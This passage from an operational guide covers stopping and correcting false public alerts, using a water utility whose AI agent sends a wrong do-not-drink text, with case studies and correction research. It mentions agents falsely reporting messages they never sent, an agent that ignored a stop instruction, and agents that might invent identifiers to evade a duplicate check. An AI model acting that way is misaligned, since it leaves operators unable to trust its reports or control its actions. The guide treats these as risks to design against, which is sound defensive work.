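### Duplicates, and tests that reach the public

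A cap of two texts a day would still allow every household to receive the same notice twice. To prevent this, the sending service can give each event a number, such as "repair 4417, first notice", record which households it has texted under that number, and refuse to text them under it again. Comparing the wording is not enough, because an agent that writes the notice again will probably phrase it differently. The number should come from the repair schedule so that the agent cannot invent a new one to get past the check.

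If the service records a text before sending it, a crash between the two steps can leave a household without the text. Sending first can result in a duplicate instead. A missed or repeated repair notice is a nuisance, but a missed contamination warning is dangerous, so the service should record first for ordinary notices and send first for warnings.

A test can email real customers by mistake, possibly more than once. Pulse Software apologised to customers after internal security testing over a weekend caused a non-production system to email them, some of them perhaps several times. The company stopped the emails only after the weekend.

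A GOV.UK Notify service in trial mode can email only its own team and addresses on an approved list, and any other request fails. Operators can also give an application a "team-only" key, a credential with the same restriction. One group of British government services uses live mode even in its test environments, because its sign-in application must be able to email every user. Most of the group's other applications have team-only keys, so the risk of emailing the public by mistake is mostly confined to the sign-in application.

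This arrangement works regardless of what the agent believes. If an agent mistakes a drill for an emergency and writes a convincing warning, the text will reach only the team. The restriction covers only that one service, however, so a test agent also needs to run where it cannot reach the public internet, as the visa-form case suggests.

### Urgent messages need their own settings

Every control in this section delays messages or can block them outright, which is unacceptable for some messages, such as earthquake alerts. Warnings lagged during the same Los Angeles fires in which the mistaken countywide alert was sent (Keller, Lauer and colleagues, 2025, *Flawed emergency alert systems meant to warn residents lagged*). Sending a do-not-drink text to the public in stages would also have almost no benefit, because customers could hardly ever reveal that the warning was false. If it were true,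 two five-minute waits would cost $10,000 to $100,000 under the earlier assumptions about illness.

A correction can run into the same obstacles. If the false text used up the hourly allowance or the two texts a day, the caps would block the message that tells people to ignore it. The utility could configure its sending service like this:

| Message | Caps | First group and hold | If replies jump |
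|---|---|---|---|
| Repair notice | 5,000 recipients; shared hourly cap; 2 texts a day | One-hour hold, then 500 households for 15 minutes | Stop the send |
| Do-not-drink warning, after approval | The approved list; no speed limit | 20 staff for two minutes, then the areas nearest the affected tap | Call the duty manager |
| Correction, after approval | Everyone who received the error; no speed limit | None | Keep sending and call the duty manager |

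The check for a missing audience and the rule that only a named person can lift a cap apply to all three rows. That person needs to have practised the override, because spending 20 minutes looking for it would delay a true warning, just as a slow sending rate would.

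## Noticing the error and stopping it in the first minutes

Caps, small first groups and holds give staff more time to act, but that only helps if they use it. If the utility's false text gets past every check at 14:00, it reaches another 20,000 households each minute, and customers spend about $80,000 on bottled water for each of those minutes. Staff therefore have to begin stopping the send before they know what went wrong.

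### The order of work

The target times below are proposals for the utility, counted from the moment someone suspects an error. Nobody appears to have measured how fast operators of AI agents do these jobs.

| Job | Who does it | Target | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error and report it | Anyone | At once | The duty operator knows |
| Halt the agent and all its copies | Duty operator | 1 minute | The sending service refuses a test request from every account the agent holds |
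| Cancel delivery | Duty operator | 2 minutes | The service's queue holds no copies of the text |
| Put one person in charge | Duty operator phones the manager on call | 3 minutes | The manager has answered and accepted |
| Freeze scheduled follow-ups | A second operator | 5 minutes | The schedule holds nothing about the event |
| Save the logs and the recipient list | A second operator | 10 minutes | A copy sits where the agent cannot change it |

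The operator stops the agent by suspending its accounts at the sending service. Telling it to stop is unreliable, as Summer Yue found with her inbox. Shutting down the program is not enough, because texts it has already handed to the service keep going out. A scheduler might also start a new copy, which would read the old one's notes and finish the job. The operator should pause the agent without deleting it, since its working text may hold the only record of how it turned micrograms into milligrams.

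Follow-ups are easy to forget. The agent may have scheduled a reminder for 16:00, a translated version, or calls to customers who have only a landline. The warning may also have spread to other systems, such as a website banner or a second agent that answers customers' questions. Someone also has to flag the laboratory record, or the next agent to read it could repeat the warning.

The saved files should include the exact text, the recipient list as it stood at 14:00, the delivery status of every number, and the agent's notes. Customers join and leave, so a list pulled the next morning will differ from the one the agent used.

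The manager in charge decides whether the message was wrong and who corrects it, even if the fault arose in someone else's system. In 2021 a tsunami warning in Alaska reached phones it was not meant for, and the agencies involved sent no correction, each for a reason that was reasonable on its own terms. The Anchorage Daily News (2021) quotes the state's emergency agency as saying it was busy reaching the communities in danger, lacked the data for a correction that evening, and left tsunami alerts to the federal warning centre. The National Weather Service said it would not correct a false alarm that it had not sent.

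The manager's first calls should include partner organisations. OPB reports that after Washington State's false tsunami sirens, emergency staff in Pacific County struggled to find out what was happening. "There was never a threat, so there was no information to gather," the county wrote afterwards.

### Who notices first

In Hawaii, staff learned of the false alert when the sender's own phone sounded. Staff in Los Angeles also realised their 2025 alert was an error only after it had gone public. An operator can discover such errors sooner by adding staff to every recipient list. The utility's texts take ten minutes to send, so one staff phone at a random place in the list would receive the text after five minutes on average. With nine phones scattered through the list, the first would receive it after about one minute, and phones at the top would receive it without that wait.

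Most staff can recognise a false laboratory reading no better than customers can, so the duty chemist's phone should be among the nine.

Recipients notice next, but they often can't tell the sender directly. Under 3GPP's *4 General PWS Requirements*, part of the standards for mobile networks, phones must not let people reply to an emergency alert, and the network collects no acknowledgement from the phones. People call the utility instead, but the call handler who hears the first specific complaint can rarely stop a send, so the utility should give its handlers a direct line to the duty operator.

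Monitoring software can detect an error even when no one is awake. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), which sets a common data format for public warnings, describes a hypothetical false alarm that officials notice immediately on their own monitoring system, such as a live map of every active warning. The utility could run a simpler monitor that phones the operator whenever the service sends more texts than the agent declared, or sends a text about drinking water with no approval on file.

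An agent may also catch its own mistake, and nothing should prevent it from pausing the send. Its account of what it has already sent should be treated with more caution.

### Checking the agent's account against the delivery logs

Agents in the AI Village often reported sending emails that they had never sent. Ordinary alerting software can mislead its users in the same way. Kofsky (2025), in *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused*, quotes a Los Angeles County official's email from 7 January 2025, two days before the countywide false alert. The software's map showed the county targeting two zones, but PBS WARN, a separate system that tracks alerts, showed only one launch. Staff made up for this by sending a separate message for each zone.

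Three records can differ after an agent's error. The agent's notes give its own account of what it did, the sending service's log lists the messages the service accepted and passed on, and the carriers' reports show which phones received them. Suppose the utility's operator stops the false text at 14:03. The agent's session ended at 14:01, so its notes list 20,000 texts. By 14:03, the service has passed 60,000 to the carriers, which report 57,000 delivered and 3,000 waiting for phones that are switched off.

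The correction should go to the service's list of 60,000 households, and a person or a program other than the agent should fetch that list. Using the agent's notes would miss 40,000 households, and using the delivery reports would miss the 3,000 whose phones will receive the false text when they come back on. A cell broadcast has no recipient list, so the operator has to save the area and times of the broadcast instead.

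### What each channel lets a sender take back

In the Common Alerting Protocol, which IPAWS uses, every message has an identifier and a type. An "Alert" starts a warning, an "Update" replaces earlier messages and a "Cancel" withdraws them. Updates and cancellations can list the messages they apply to in a "references" field. In OASIS's example, when officials cancel a false alarm, telephone diallers stop calling, highway signs return to normal and broadcasters deliver the cancellation to the public.

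In practice, a Cancel does less than that. Ham (2019), writing as IPAWS's systems architect in the email *CAP Cancel question*, explained that a Cancel immediately takes a phone alert out of service but does not send an "all clear". It has almost no effect on television and radio, because stations rarely repeat an alert and a Cancel does not create a new broadcast. Its meaning on the public web feed is undefined, so every site or app that reads the feed has to interpret it. IPAWS also rejects a Cancel for an alert that has already expired.

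"Cancel" is ambiguous even among the people who issue warnings. Gerber (2019) wrote in an email thread that the US National Weather Service uses it heavily for warnings that have ended, as well as for those sent in error. Software that receives a Cancel message therefore can't determine whether the danger has passed or never existed.

An Update replaces the phone alert with new text, which stops the error and corrects it in one step. If the correction is already written, staff should send it as an Update. If it isn't, they should cancel the alert immediately and send the correction later as a new alert, because the false alert stays active while they draft.

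In cell broadcast, each base station keeps sending a phone alert to all phones in range, so a phone switched on an hour later still receives it. The repeats can come about every 1.9 seconds for more than a day, and 3GPP's *9.3 Parameters* lets a sender set them to continue until someone stops them. To stop them, the network sends the base station a "kill" request with the message's identifier and serial number. The station then discards the message and lists the areas where it stopped.

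Under 3GPP's *8.12 Warning Message Transmission Procedures*, a warning without a list of areas goes out from every cell the base station controls, and a kill request without one stops the warning in every cell. Defaulting to every cell is sensible for stopping a message but dangerous for starting one.

| Channel | What the sender can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | Cancel the broadcast, or replace it with an Update | The alert on every phone that received it |
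| Television and radio alerts | Almost nothing; correcting the error takes a new alert | Whatever people saw or heard |
| Email | Delete unsent copies; recall copies inside the sender's own organisation | Every copy delivered outside it |
| SMS | Delete texts still in the queue | Every delivered text |
| App notifications | Replace a notification with a later one that has the same identifier | What people read before the replacement arrived |
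| Messaging apps | On many apps, delete a message for everyone within a time limit | Screenshots and forwarded copies |
| Social posts | Delete the post or, on some sites, edit it | Screenshots, quotations and news reports |
| Web feeds | Publish a new entry that refers to the old one | Copies that other sites have already fetched |

Microsoft's message recall removes email only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation. It would help if an agent emailed the whole staff by mistake, but not if it emailed a utility's customers, whose mailboxes are elsewhere. The utility can replace a mistaken app notification sent to customers, but only if the original had an identifier, so it should include one in every notification it sends.

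Deleting a message without comment can make things worse, because someone who read the warning and comes back to check can't tell whether the danger has passed or the page is broken. Google's *Event changes or expiration* tells publishers of alert feeds to leave the old alert alone, issue a new one that refers to it, and remove the old one after 24 to 48 hours. Its example is a tsunami cancellation from 2013, which lists the three earlier messages it replaces.

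Carriers keep trying to deliver a text to a phone that is off, often for a day or more. Many text services let the sender set an expiry time, which stops these attempts even if nobody remembers to cancel the message. A notice of repairs that end at 17:00 should expire at 17:00. A water contamination warning should expire later, since a customer who switches on a phone in the morning still needs to know about it.

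### Los Angeles, 9 January 2025

Wildfires had been burning in Los Angeles County for two days when the Kenneth Fire broke out near West Hills. At 3:56 p.m., staff issued a phone alert meant for the area around that fire, according to a letter the county sent to Congress (Los Angeles County, 2025). The alert went to nearly 10 million people, some of them in neighbouring counties.

The staff had chosen the right area. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the polygon outlining it on a map never reached the phone-alert channel of IPAWS. The county's software, made by Genasys, did not warn anyone that the polygon was missing. Newer phones receive the polygon with the alert and, as FEMA describes, use their own location to check whether they are inside it. Without the polygon, they could not do this.

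Genasys disputes the congressional finding of a software failure. It attributes the error to a local network disruption and says its other channels carried the correct area. Both accounts could be true, because a network fault could have dropped the polygon and the software could still have sent the alert without it. Within 48 hours Genasys had added a check that the targeting data match before an alert goes out, so the check was feasible before the error.

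Staff did not notice the error until the message was public, then cancelled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. County supervisor Janice Hahn posted on X that the alert had gone countywide by mistake and that a correction was coming, according to KFI AM 640's *More Erroneous Emergency Alerts Raise Frustrations* (2025). According to the congressional summary, the correction reached phones 20 minutes after the cancellation. This is consistent with the 22 minutes between the two messages that CNN's Holly Yan reported in *A ‘dangerously unacceptable breakdown’ led to errant or delayed evacuation warnings*. Most of the delay in correcting the error therefore came after staff had cancelled the alert.

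Those 20 minutes mattered because the alert told people to be ready to evacuate from "your area" without naming one. Someone 40 miles from the fire could not tell from the text that it was meant for others. The cancellation also stopped the warning from reaching any phone near the Kenneth Fire that had not yet received it. After cancelling a true warning that went to too many people, staff have to send it again to the right ones.

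Before dawn the next day, phones received the same alert again. The county had already lifted the Kenneth Fire warnings, but the alert carried no date or time, so people who woke to it could not tell it was old. One resident received it twice, 34 minutes apart. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro mention reports of 11 repeats.

County staff did not know where the alerts were coming from either, and texted each other photographs of them to work it out. One assured a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." According to Kofsky, the county told the Federal Communications Commission, through a generic mailbox, that it had no active alerts and that all its efforts to stop the messages had failed.

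The county's letter of 1 April passed on an initial explanation from federal partners that cell towers had lost power, kept old alerts in memory and released them when they came back on. Garcia's May summary rejected downed towers as the cause of duplicate and delayed alerts and pointed instead to network overload, a lack of unique message identifiers and long alert durations. The summary drew on answers from the county, Genasys, FEMA and the FCC, so it rests on more information than the county had. Neither document contains measurements that would settle the question.

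The mobile standards suggest how the later explanation could work. Under 3GPP's *8 MS/UE Functionality*, a phone outside Japan ignores a warning if it has shown one with the same identifier and serial number from the same network in the past 24 hours. The Friday repeats came about 12 hours after the first alert, so phones that had already displayed it should have ignored them unless the identifier or serial number had changed or the phone had moved to another network. A long duration makes a repeat more likely because the message stays available for longer. This is an inference from the standards, not a finding about these phones.

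Either way, the county's screen showed no active alerts while phones kept sounding. Some of the repeats came from other agencies' alerts, so cancelling its own more carefully would not have prevented them all. The county could have made them harmless by naming the place and time in the text. According to the Long Beach Post (2025), the congressional report suggested "Calabasas/Agoura Hills" in place of "your area". In its letter, the county says it already identified locations, either in the text or through a link to a map, but the alert of 9 January had only the link. The county has since added the date and time to its templates.

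When a customer receives the same text twice, the network may be repeating an old text, or a copy of the AI agent may still be sending. If every text ends with a short reference number, the operator can use a customer's photograph to look up the message in the service's log. If the log has one entry for that number, the network is repeating an old text. If it has more than one entry, or none, something is still sending.

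Nobody has fully explained the original fault. Genasys could not reproduce it, and the congressional report suggested that the county's independent review look further. The review did not cover the false alert. In *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, a county official told KNX News that the review's scope was limited to the Palisades and Eaton fires. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* notes that the county had first used the new software in a real emergency only a month earlier. Despite this inexperience, staff had set the area correctly, so more training would probably not have kept the alert from going countywide.

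### What to prepare

Whoever is on duty should be able to halt a send without asking anyone. Suppose the utility's operator begins to doubt the text at 14:03, when 140,000 households have yet to receive it. If the text is false, stopping it saves those households about $560,000. If it is true, a ten-minute pause costs $7,000 to $70,000 under the earlier assumptions about illness. Stopping is the better choice if the chance that the text is false is above roughly 1% for a $7,000 pause, or 11% for a $70,000 pause.

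A hunch is enough to justify a pause. But the manager must confirm or lift the pause within ten minutes, because if the warning is true, people will keep drinking the water while it is on hold. The rule does not apply to a siren for a tsunami minutes from shore, where people could die because of a pause.

In Los Angeles, staff could have sent a prewritten correction as an Update at about the time they cancelled the alert. The utility needs one template for each kind of error, because a warning sent to too many people is still correct for some of them, unlike a warning based on a false reading. Each template should have blanks for the place, the time and the reference number of the wrong message, and a manager should approve the wording in advance.

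At least two people on every shift should have recently used the separate account that the utility keeps for corrections. A second sender is also worth arranging. From 10 to 30 January, the state's emergency office sent Los Angeles County's phone alerts from a different system, in place of the county's own software. County staff still chose the area and wrote the text. A water utility could make the same arrangement with its county.

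**Timed drills.** No published study appears to show that drills shorten the time to correct an error. Hawaii's agency drilled often, but its drills didn't include sending a correction, and correcting its false alert took 38 minutes. Los Angeles staff, who had sent dozens of alerts during the fires, cancelled the false one quickly but then took 20 minutes to issue a follow-up message of a few words. Both cases are consistent with staff getting quicker only at what they practise, but two cases can't establish that.

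Drills find delays that nobody knew about. In a live exercise in 2024, Sonoma County in California scheduled a test call to the town of Windsor for 11:00, but the calls began at 11:09. The county's *2024 Alert and Warning Exercise After Action Report* explains that the system gives scheduled messages lower priority than emergency ones and queues all the contact records, 30,590 in this case, before it dials the first. The calls then took about 19 minutes. At that rate, phoning the utility's 200,000 households would take more than two hours, so a correction by phone call alone would be far too slow.

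Operators can't rely on national tests for this practice. James (2026) reports in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today’s Emergency Alert Test* that the US test on 17 November 2026 went out on television and radio but not to phones, which were last included in 2023.

A drill can become a false alert, as in Hawaii and Ontario. The Common Alerting Protocol has separate status codes for exercises and tests, and under the 3GPP standard, ordinary phones silently discard a broadcast whose emergency indication is "test". The drill system should set these values automatically so that neither an agent nor an operator has to remember them.

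The utility could send a false text to a staff-only list several times a year and record when someone notices it, halts the agent, empties the queue and releases the correction. Staff should know the week of the drill but not the hour. At least one drill should take place with a single operator on shift and the manager's phone switched off, early on a weekend morning, when the Hawaii and Ontario alerts went out.

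## Writing a correction that people will act on

By 14:08 in the worked example, the utility has stopped sending texts, but 60,000 households have already received one telling them not to drink the water. A correction saves them money only if they believe it and don't go to the shop. Psychologists have studied for decades how people give up false beliefs, mostly using invented news stories. Far fewer researchers have studied what people do when an authority withdraws a warning.

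### Why a false claim outlives its correction

In the standard experiment, people read a report of a warehouse fire in a series of short messages. The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used this scenario in 1988, as did Johnson and Seifert in 1994. One message gave the cause as oil paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a closet. A later message contained a correction that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions, some of which required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

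Many people who remembered the withdrawal still blamed the paint and gas. In these experiments, researchers count how often each person's answers rely on the withdrawn cause, then compare that count with the counts for people who read no correction and people who never read about the paint. A correction typically halves the count at best, and often leaves it higher than among people who never saw the false claim. Johnson and Seifert named this lingering reliance the continued influence effect.

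Psychologists have two main explanations for why a false claim can still influence people after a correction. First, readers build an account of what happened, and a bare correction removes the cause without supplying another. People would rather keep an account with a wrong cause than one with no cause. Second, people store both the false claim and the correction in memory, and when asked later they sometimes recall only the claim.

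Suppose a customer's child has a stomach ache the morning after the false text. The customer might blame the tap water because nobody told her what the laboratory found, or because the ache reminds her of the warning but not the correction. A good correction guards against both by stating the true finding and identifying the original message clearly enough that people remember the warning and the correction together.

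### How much corrections help on average

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on a common scale, usually d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At d = 0.39, the average person who read a correction believes the false claim less strongly than about 65% of the people who did not read one.

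Chan, Jones, Jamieson and Albarracín (2017) combined 52 effects from 6,878 people and found that corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but that a large part of the false belief persisted. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had a small remaining influence after a correction (r = −.05, or about 0.1 on the d scale).

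A later meta-analysis was more discouraging. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Chan and Albarracín, concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. The original article reported an average d of 0.19, based on 205 effects from 74 reports with 60,861 participants. Chan and Albarracín then found mistakes in how they had coded some effects, according to Simmons (2025) in *Meaningless Means #4*. The corrected average is 0.11, based on 245 effects from 75 studies. Neither average differs reliably from zero.

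Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the null result comes from averaging two different effects. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100 before reading it, 60 after reading it, and 40 after reading a correction. The meta-analysis would count the 20-point drop as a positive effect, and the 20 points by which belief still exceeds its starting level as a negative effect of the same size. The average would be zero, although the correction reversed half of the increase in belief. Simmons separated the two effects in the meta-analysis data and found that corrections reduced belief by d = 0.48, while d = 0.39 of the false belief persisted.

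In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) answer that they use "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it, so they wanted a score that compares the effect of a correction with how much of the false belief remained. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, and combining the two measures kept the most data. They also found signs of publication bias, as studies in which the correction barely worked or the false belief barely persisted seem to be missing from the literature. The combined data looked more symmetrical, which they take as a reason to combine the measures.

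That last argument is weak, because two biases in opposite directions can produce a balanced picture while both are still present. But the bias is a good reason for caution about the reported average for corrections alone (d = 0.39). The true figure is probably lower. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and reproduced its main results, but found that the strength of the debunking effect depended on the statistical method.

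The two sides also disagree about how often other researchers have misread the meta-analysis. Of 52 papers that cite it, Butler's team counted 18 that treat corrections of science claims as ineffective, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

They agree on more than this exchange suggests. Albarracín and Butler's co-author Briony Swire-Thompson both signed the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. An operator can rely on that conclusion, but none of the averages gives the share of people who will stop believing a false text, so it is still only an assumption in the worked example that a prompt correction halves the number of buyers.

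### How a false alert differs from a laboratory story

Van der Linden and colleagues note that beliefs tied to political identity are especially hard to change. Beliefs about a laboratory reading are seldom tied to it, and hardly anyone wants their tap water to be contaminated, so a false contamination alert should in these respects be easier to correct than a false claim about vaccines or the climate.

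Other differences make correction harder. The utility is a credible source, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from one. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found that false claims from real life are harder to correct than ones invented for experiments. People in an experiment also read the claim and then the correction at a desk, whereas the utility's customers may be driving or at work, and some will open the correction before the warning.

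People also act within minutes, and ignoring a true warning can cost them far more than obeying a false one. Suppose a household thinks that drinking contaminated water would cost it $500 in illness and lost work, while bottled water costs $10. Buying water makes sense whenever the household sees more than a 2% chance that the warning is true. A correction that cut its belief from 80% to 10% would be a great success in a laboratory, but the household would still buy water.

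Few people do this calculation, but many would think that buying water is the safe choice. Chan and Albarracín make the related point that a small drop in belief may not change behaviour. A correction to a safety warning therefore has to remove nearly all doubt, which the word "cancelled" cannot do.

### What to put in the correction

Fact-checkers used to worry about repeating a false claim, because repetition makes a claim familiar and people tend to believe familiar claims. Part of the worry came from a much-cited but unpublished experiment on vaccine information. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested whether the worry was justified. Some people read the false claim before the fact, others read the fact first, and in three of the experiments another group read only facts.

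The format of the correction made little difference. In the two experiments that included uncorrected claims, every format lowered belief compared with those claims. In the experiment with the longest delay, the choice of format explained about 2% of the variation in belief, while the comparison that included uncorrected claims explained 28%. The few differences between formats were in opposite directions. Putting the fact first gave more accurate answers to one question about climate scientists, while putting the false claim first worked better when people answered one to three weeks later.

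Some people who read a correction will never have seen the original message. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested whether a correction could lead such people to believe the false claim. After a delay, people who had read only a fact-check rated the false claims at 3.99 on average, compared with 4.29 for people who had read nothing and 5.06 for people who had read only the claims. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, so there was no sign that the fact-checks had spread the claims. The utility can therefore mention its false warning once, so that people know which message it is correcting.

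The correction should also replace the false claim with a true one, which for the utility is the real laboratory result. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only calls the earlier information incorrect, from a refutation, which gives an alternative explanation. Refutations work better than retractions, and longer refutations appear to work better than one-sentence ones.

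The correction needs to say that the water is safe as well as that the warning was wrong. In the longest of Swire-Thompson's experiments, people who read only corrected myths later doubted true statements on the same subjects. The researchers suspect that the design of the test caused this. Still, a customer who learns only that the warning was a mistake could reasonably remain unsure whether the tap water is safe.

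Explaining how the error arose seems to help less. Psychologists showed the warehouse report to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. One group read no correction, and the other three read that the claim about the closet was false. Of those three, one was also told it had been an honest mistake, and another that it had been a lie. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but the researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped further. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, also found no benefit from explaining the error.

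That result may not fully apply to alerts. A customer who learns that an alert was a mistake also learns why her phone sounded, whereas a reader who learns that a reporter made a mistake still doesn't know what started the warehouse fire. The utility could state the cause in a few words and leave the full account for later.

### Who should send it, when and how often

Walter and Tukachinsky found that a correction works better when it comes from the source of the false claim. The utility should therefore send the correction under the same sender name as the false text. In Seoul, the ministry corrected the city's alert, and the mayor then disputed that the alert had been a mistake.

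*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment, found that people believe a correction more when its source has expertise and integrity. A utility that has just sent a false warning may have lost some credibility on both. If the county health department posts the same statement at the same time, customers who look for confirmation will find consistent information.

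Software may deliver the correction. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that corrections work equally well whether they appear to come from an algorithm or from another user, and whatever their tone. But a person, not the agent that sent the false text, should fill in the prewritten template. The agent's notes may still contain the wrong reading, and it could easily produce a well-phrased compromise, such as advice to limit drinking as a precaution.

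In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 36 headlines, half of them false. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after it. A week later, tags shown after the headline had reduced misjudgments by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent effect. The researchers think people remembered the tags shown afterward better because they worked as feedback on a judgment already made.

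"After" in this experiment meant on the next screen, so the result does not show that a sender should wait. The researchers suggest that a longer delay might help memory even more but did not test one. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective the longer they come after the false claim. For an alert, what people do in the next ten minutes also matters far more than what they remember a week later. The utility should send its correction as soon as someone confirms the error.

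The utility needs to confirm a correction before sending it, because wrongly telling people to drink contaminated water would be worse than the original mistake. A duty chemist who has the laboratory's report on screen can do this in about a minute. If the check takes much longer, the utility needs an interim text that tells people what to do while they wait, such as "We are checking our 2 PM warning. Until we text you again, do not drink tap water." Some customers may put off buying bottled water if they expect an answer soon. Nobody appears to have tested this type of message.

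The evidence for repeating a correction is thin. Baruch and Still (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Memory for Wireless Emergency Alerts*, had students play a card game that a tornado alert interrupted. Students who saw the alert three times answered 46% of questions about it correctly, compared with 22% of those who saw it once. Only 35 students provided usable data, 12 of whom saw the alert three times. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers merged two of their three groups. The students also could not reread the alert, as people can with a text.

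The correction is also worth repeating later, because in Swire-Thompson's longest experiment, belief in the corrected myths was higher after three weeks than after one. One immediate correction and one reminder that evening seem a sensible minimum. The reminder should open with the word "Reminder" and give the date, because people in Los Angeles who received the same undated alert twice could not tell whether the second was new. The false text should not reach anyone a second time, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that repeating a false claim before correcting it makes the correction less effective.

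### What people want to know after a false alarm

In May 2020 ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system, told people in Ridgecrest, California, to take cover from an earthquake that never came. A series of strong earthquakes had hit the area ten months earlier, and many people sheltered for a long time. Nolan (2023), in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*, quotes the follow-up message, which described the alert as "cancelled", added that it "requires investigation", and told people who had protected themselves "well done".

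Sutton, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages*, interviewed 40 people in Ridgecrest and then held focus groups elsewhere in Southern California. People did not understand what was being investigated, and most disliked the compliment. They most wanted an explicit statement that they were safe. Some preferred wording such as "no further action is required". One participant pointed out that nobody can promise an earthquake isn't coming. The utility has an easier task because a laboratory can test its water.

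The evidence above comes from a real false alert, but it covers what people said they wanted, not what they did. In *Are We Safe Yet?*, Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025) ran an experiment in which 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, imagined receiving an alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then read a follow-up on the alert's status, such as that it had expired. Others read a follow-up explaining that the danger was over and what they could now do. A control group got no follow-up.

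Each follow-up made people less afraid and less angry, and led them to rate the sender as more credible and more open. Messages about danger and action did significantly better on many measures than those about the alert's status, and most participants preferred them. This is the closest experimental evidence on how to word a correction, though participants imagined the danger and the researchers did not record what participants did next.

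Authorities rarely send follow-ups, and those they do send often focus on the alert's status. FEMA's *IPAWS Tip # 31* (2020) suggests that someone who is only cancelling a message may not need to send an update. Skipping the update is reasonable when a road closure has ended, but after a false alert it can leave people who read the warning still believing it.

*The Post-Alert Lexicon* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2025) provides message templates for 45 hazards and for missing-person cases, and advises against the phrase "all clear". *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) gives a general template that names the sender, hazard, place and time, describes the hazard as "no longer threatening", and tells people which activities they can resume. The utility should change the phrase "no longer threatening", because customers would conclude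 that the water had been dangerous and worry about what they drank at lunch.

### A poor correction and a good one

Phone alerts in the United States can hold up to 360 characters, so a correction within that limit works as an alert or as a text. The utility, here called City Water, might send this one, which has 276:

> City Water: We have cancelled the earlier DO NOT DRINK alert because of a data anomaly, and we are investigating. If you acted on the alert, you did the right thing. We apologize for any inconvenience. We will post updates on our website.

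The correction doesn't say whether the water is safe to drink. Its most prominent words are "DO NOT DRINK", which could look like a second warning on a locked phone that shows only the first line. "Earlier" doesn't identify a message. "Cancelled" could mean that the danger has passed or that it never existed, and "data anomaly" is jargon for a mistake. People in Ridgecrest objected to "under investigation" and "well done". The sentence about taking water quality seriously gives no information, the apology doesn't admit an error, and the last sentence sends customers elsewhere for the answer they need.

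A better version has 329 characters:

> City Water: Your tap water is SAFE to drink and has been safe all day. Our "do not drink" text at 2 PM on May 6 was WRONG. The lab result was within the legal limit, but our system misread it. You can drink, cook and bathe as usual. You do not need bottled water. For questions, call 555-0100. Sent May 6, 2:08 PM. Ref 0173 replaces 0172.

| Words | Purpose | Support |
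|---|---|---|
| City Water | Shows that the sender of the error is correcting it | Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis |
| Your tap water is SAFE to drink | Answers the most urgent question, in the part a locked phone shows | Ridgecrest interviews; Portland experiment |
| and was safe all day | Reassures people who drank some before they read the warning | Reasoning |
| Our "do not drink" text at 2 PM on May 6 was WRONG | Identifies one message and repeats its claim once, without capitals | Experiments on repeating false claims; the undated alerts in Los Angeles |
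| The lab result was within the legal limit | Replaces the false finding with the true one | Experiments on refutations |
| but our system misread it | Explains why the phone sounded | Reasoning; experiments found no gain in belief |
| You can drink, cook and bathe as usual | Tells people what they can resume | Portland experiment |
| You do not need bottled water | Names the costly action and stops it | Reasoning |
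| Questions? Call 555-0100 | Gives people who still doubt the text somewhere to check | Reasoning |
| Sent May 6, 2:08 PM | Lets someone who switches on a phone the next day put the two texts in order | The undated alerts in Los Angeles |
| Ref 0173 replaces 0172 | Lets staff trace both texts in the log | Reasoning |

The phone number should lead to a recorded message, because calls from the public overwhelmed the staff in Hawaii. A web link would use more characters for little benefit. In an experiment in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, short corrections with a link did not work significantly better than those without one. The 31 unused characters leave room for a brief apology.

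"Safe all day" is a strong claim, so the utility should make it only if its other readings support it, as they do in the worked example. Otherwise the chemist should delete the phrase.

No one has tested this text as a whole. The utility could show both versions to a few hundred customers who have just read the false warning, and ask each whether they would now drink from the tap and whether they would still buy water. Those answers would be more useful than a belief rating, though people may not do what they say they would.

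### When the error is of another kind

The templates for other kinds of error need different openings. These examples rest on reasoning alone:

| Error | Opening of the correction |
|---|---|
| A true warning went to too many people | If you live on Mill Street, keep following our 2 PM warning and do not drink tap water. Everywhere else, tap water is safe. |
| A test went to the public | Your tap water is safe. Our 2 PM text was a test that we sent to you by mistake. |
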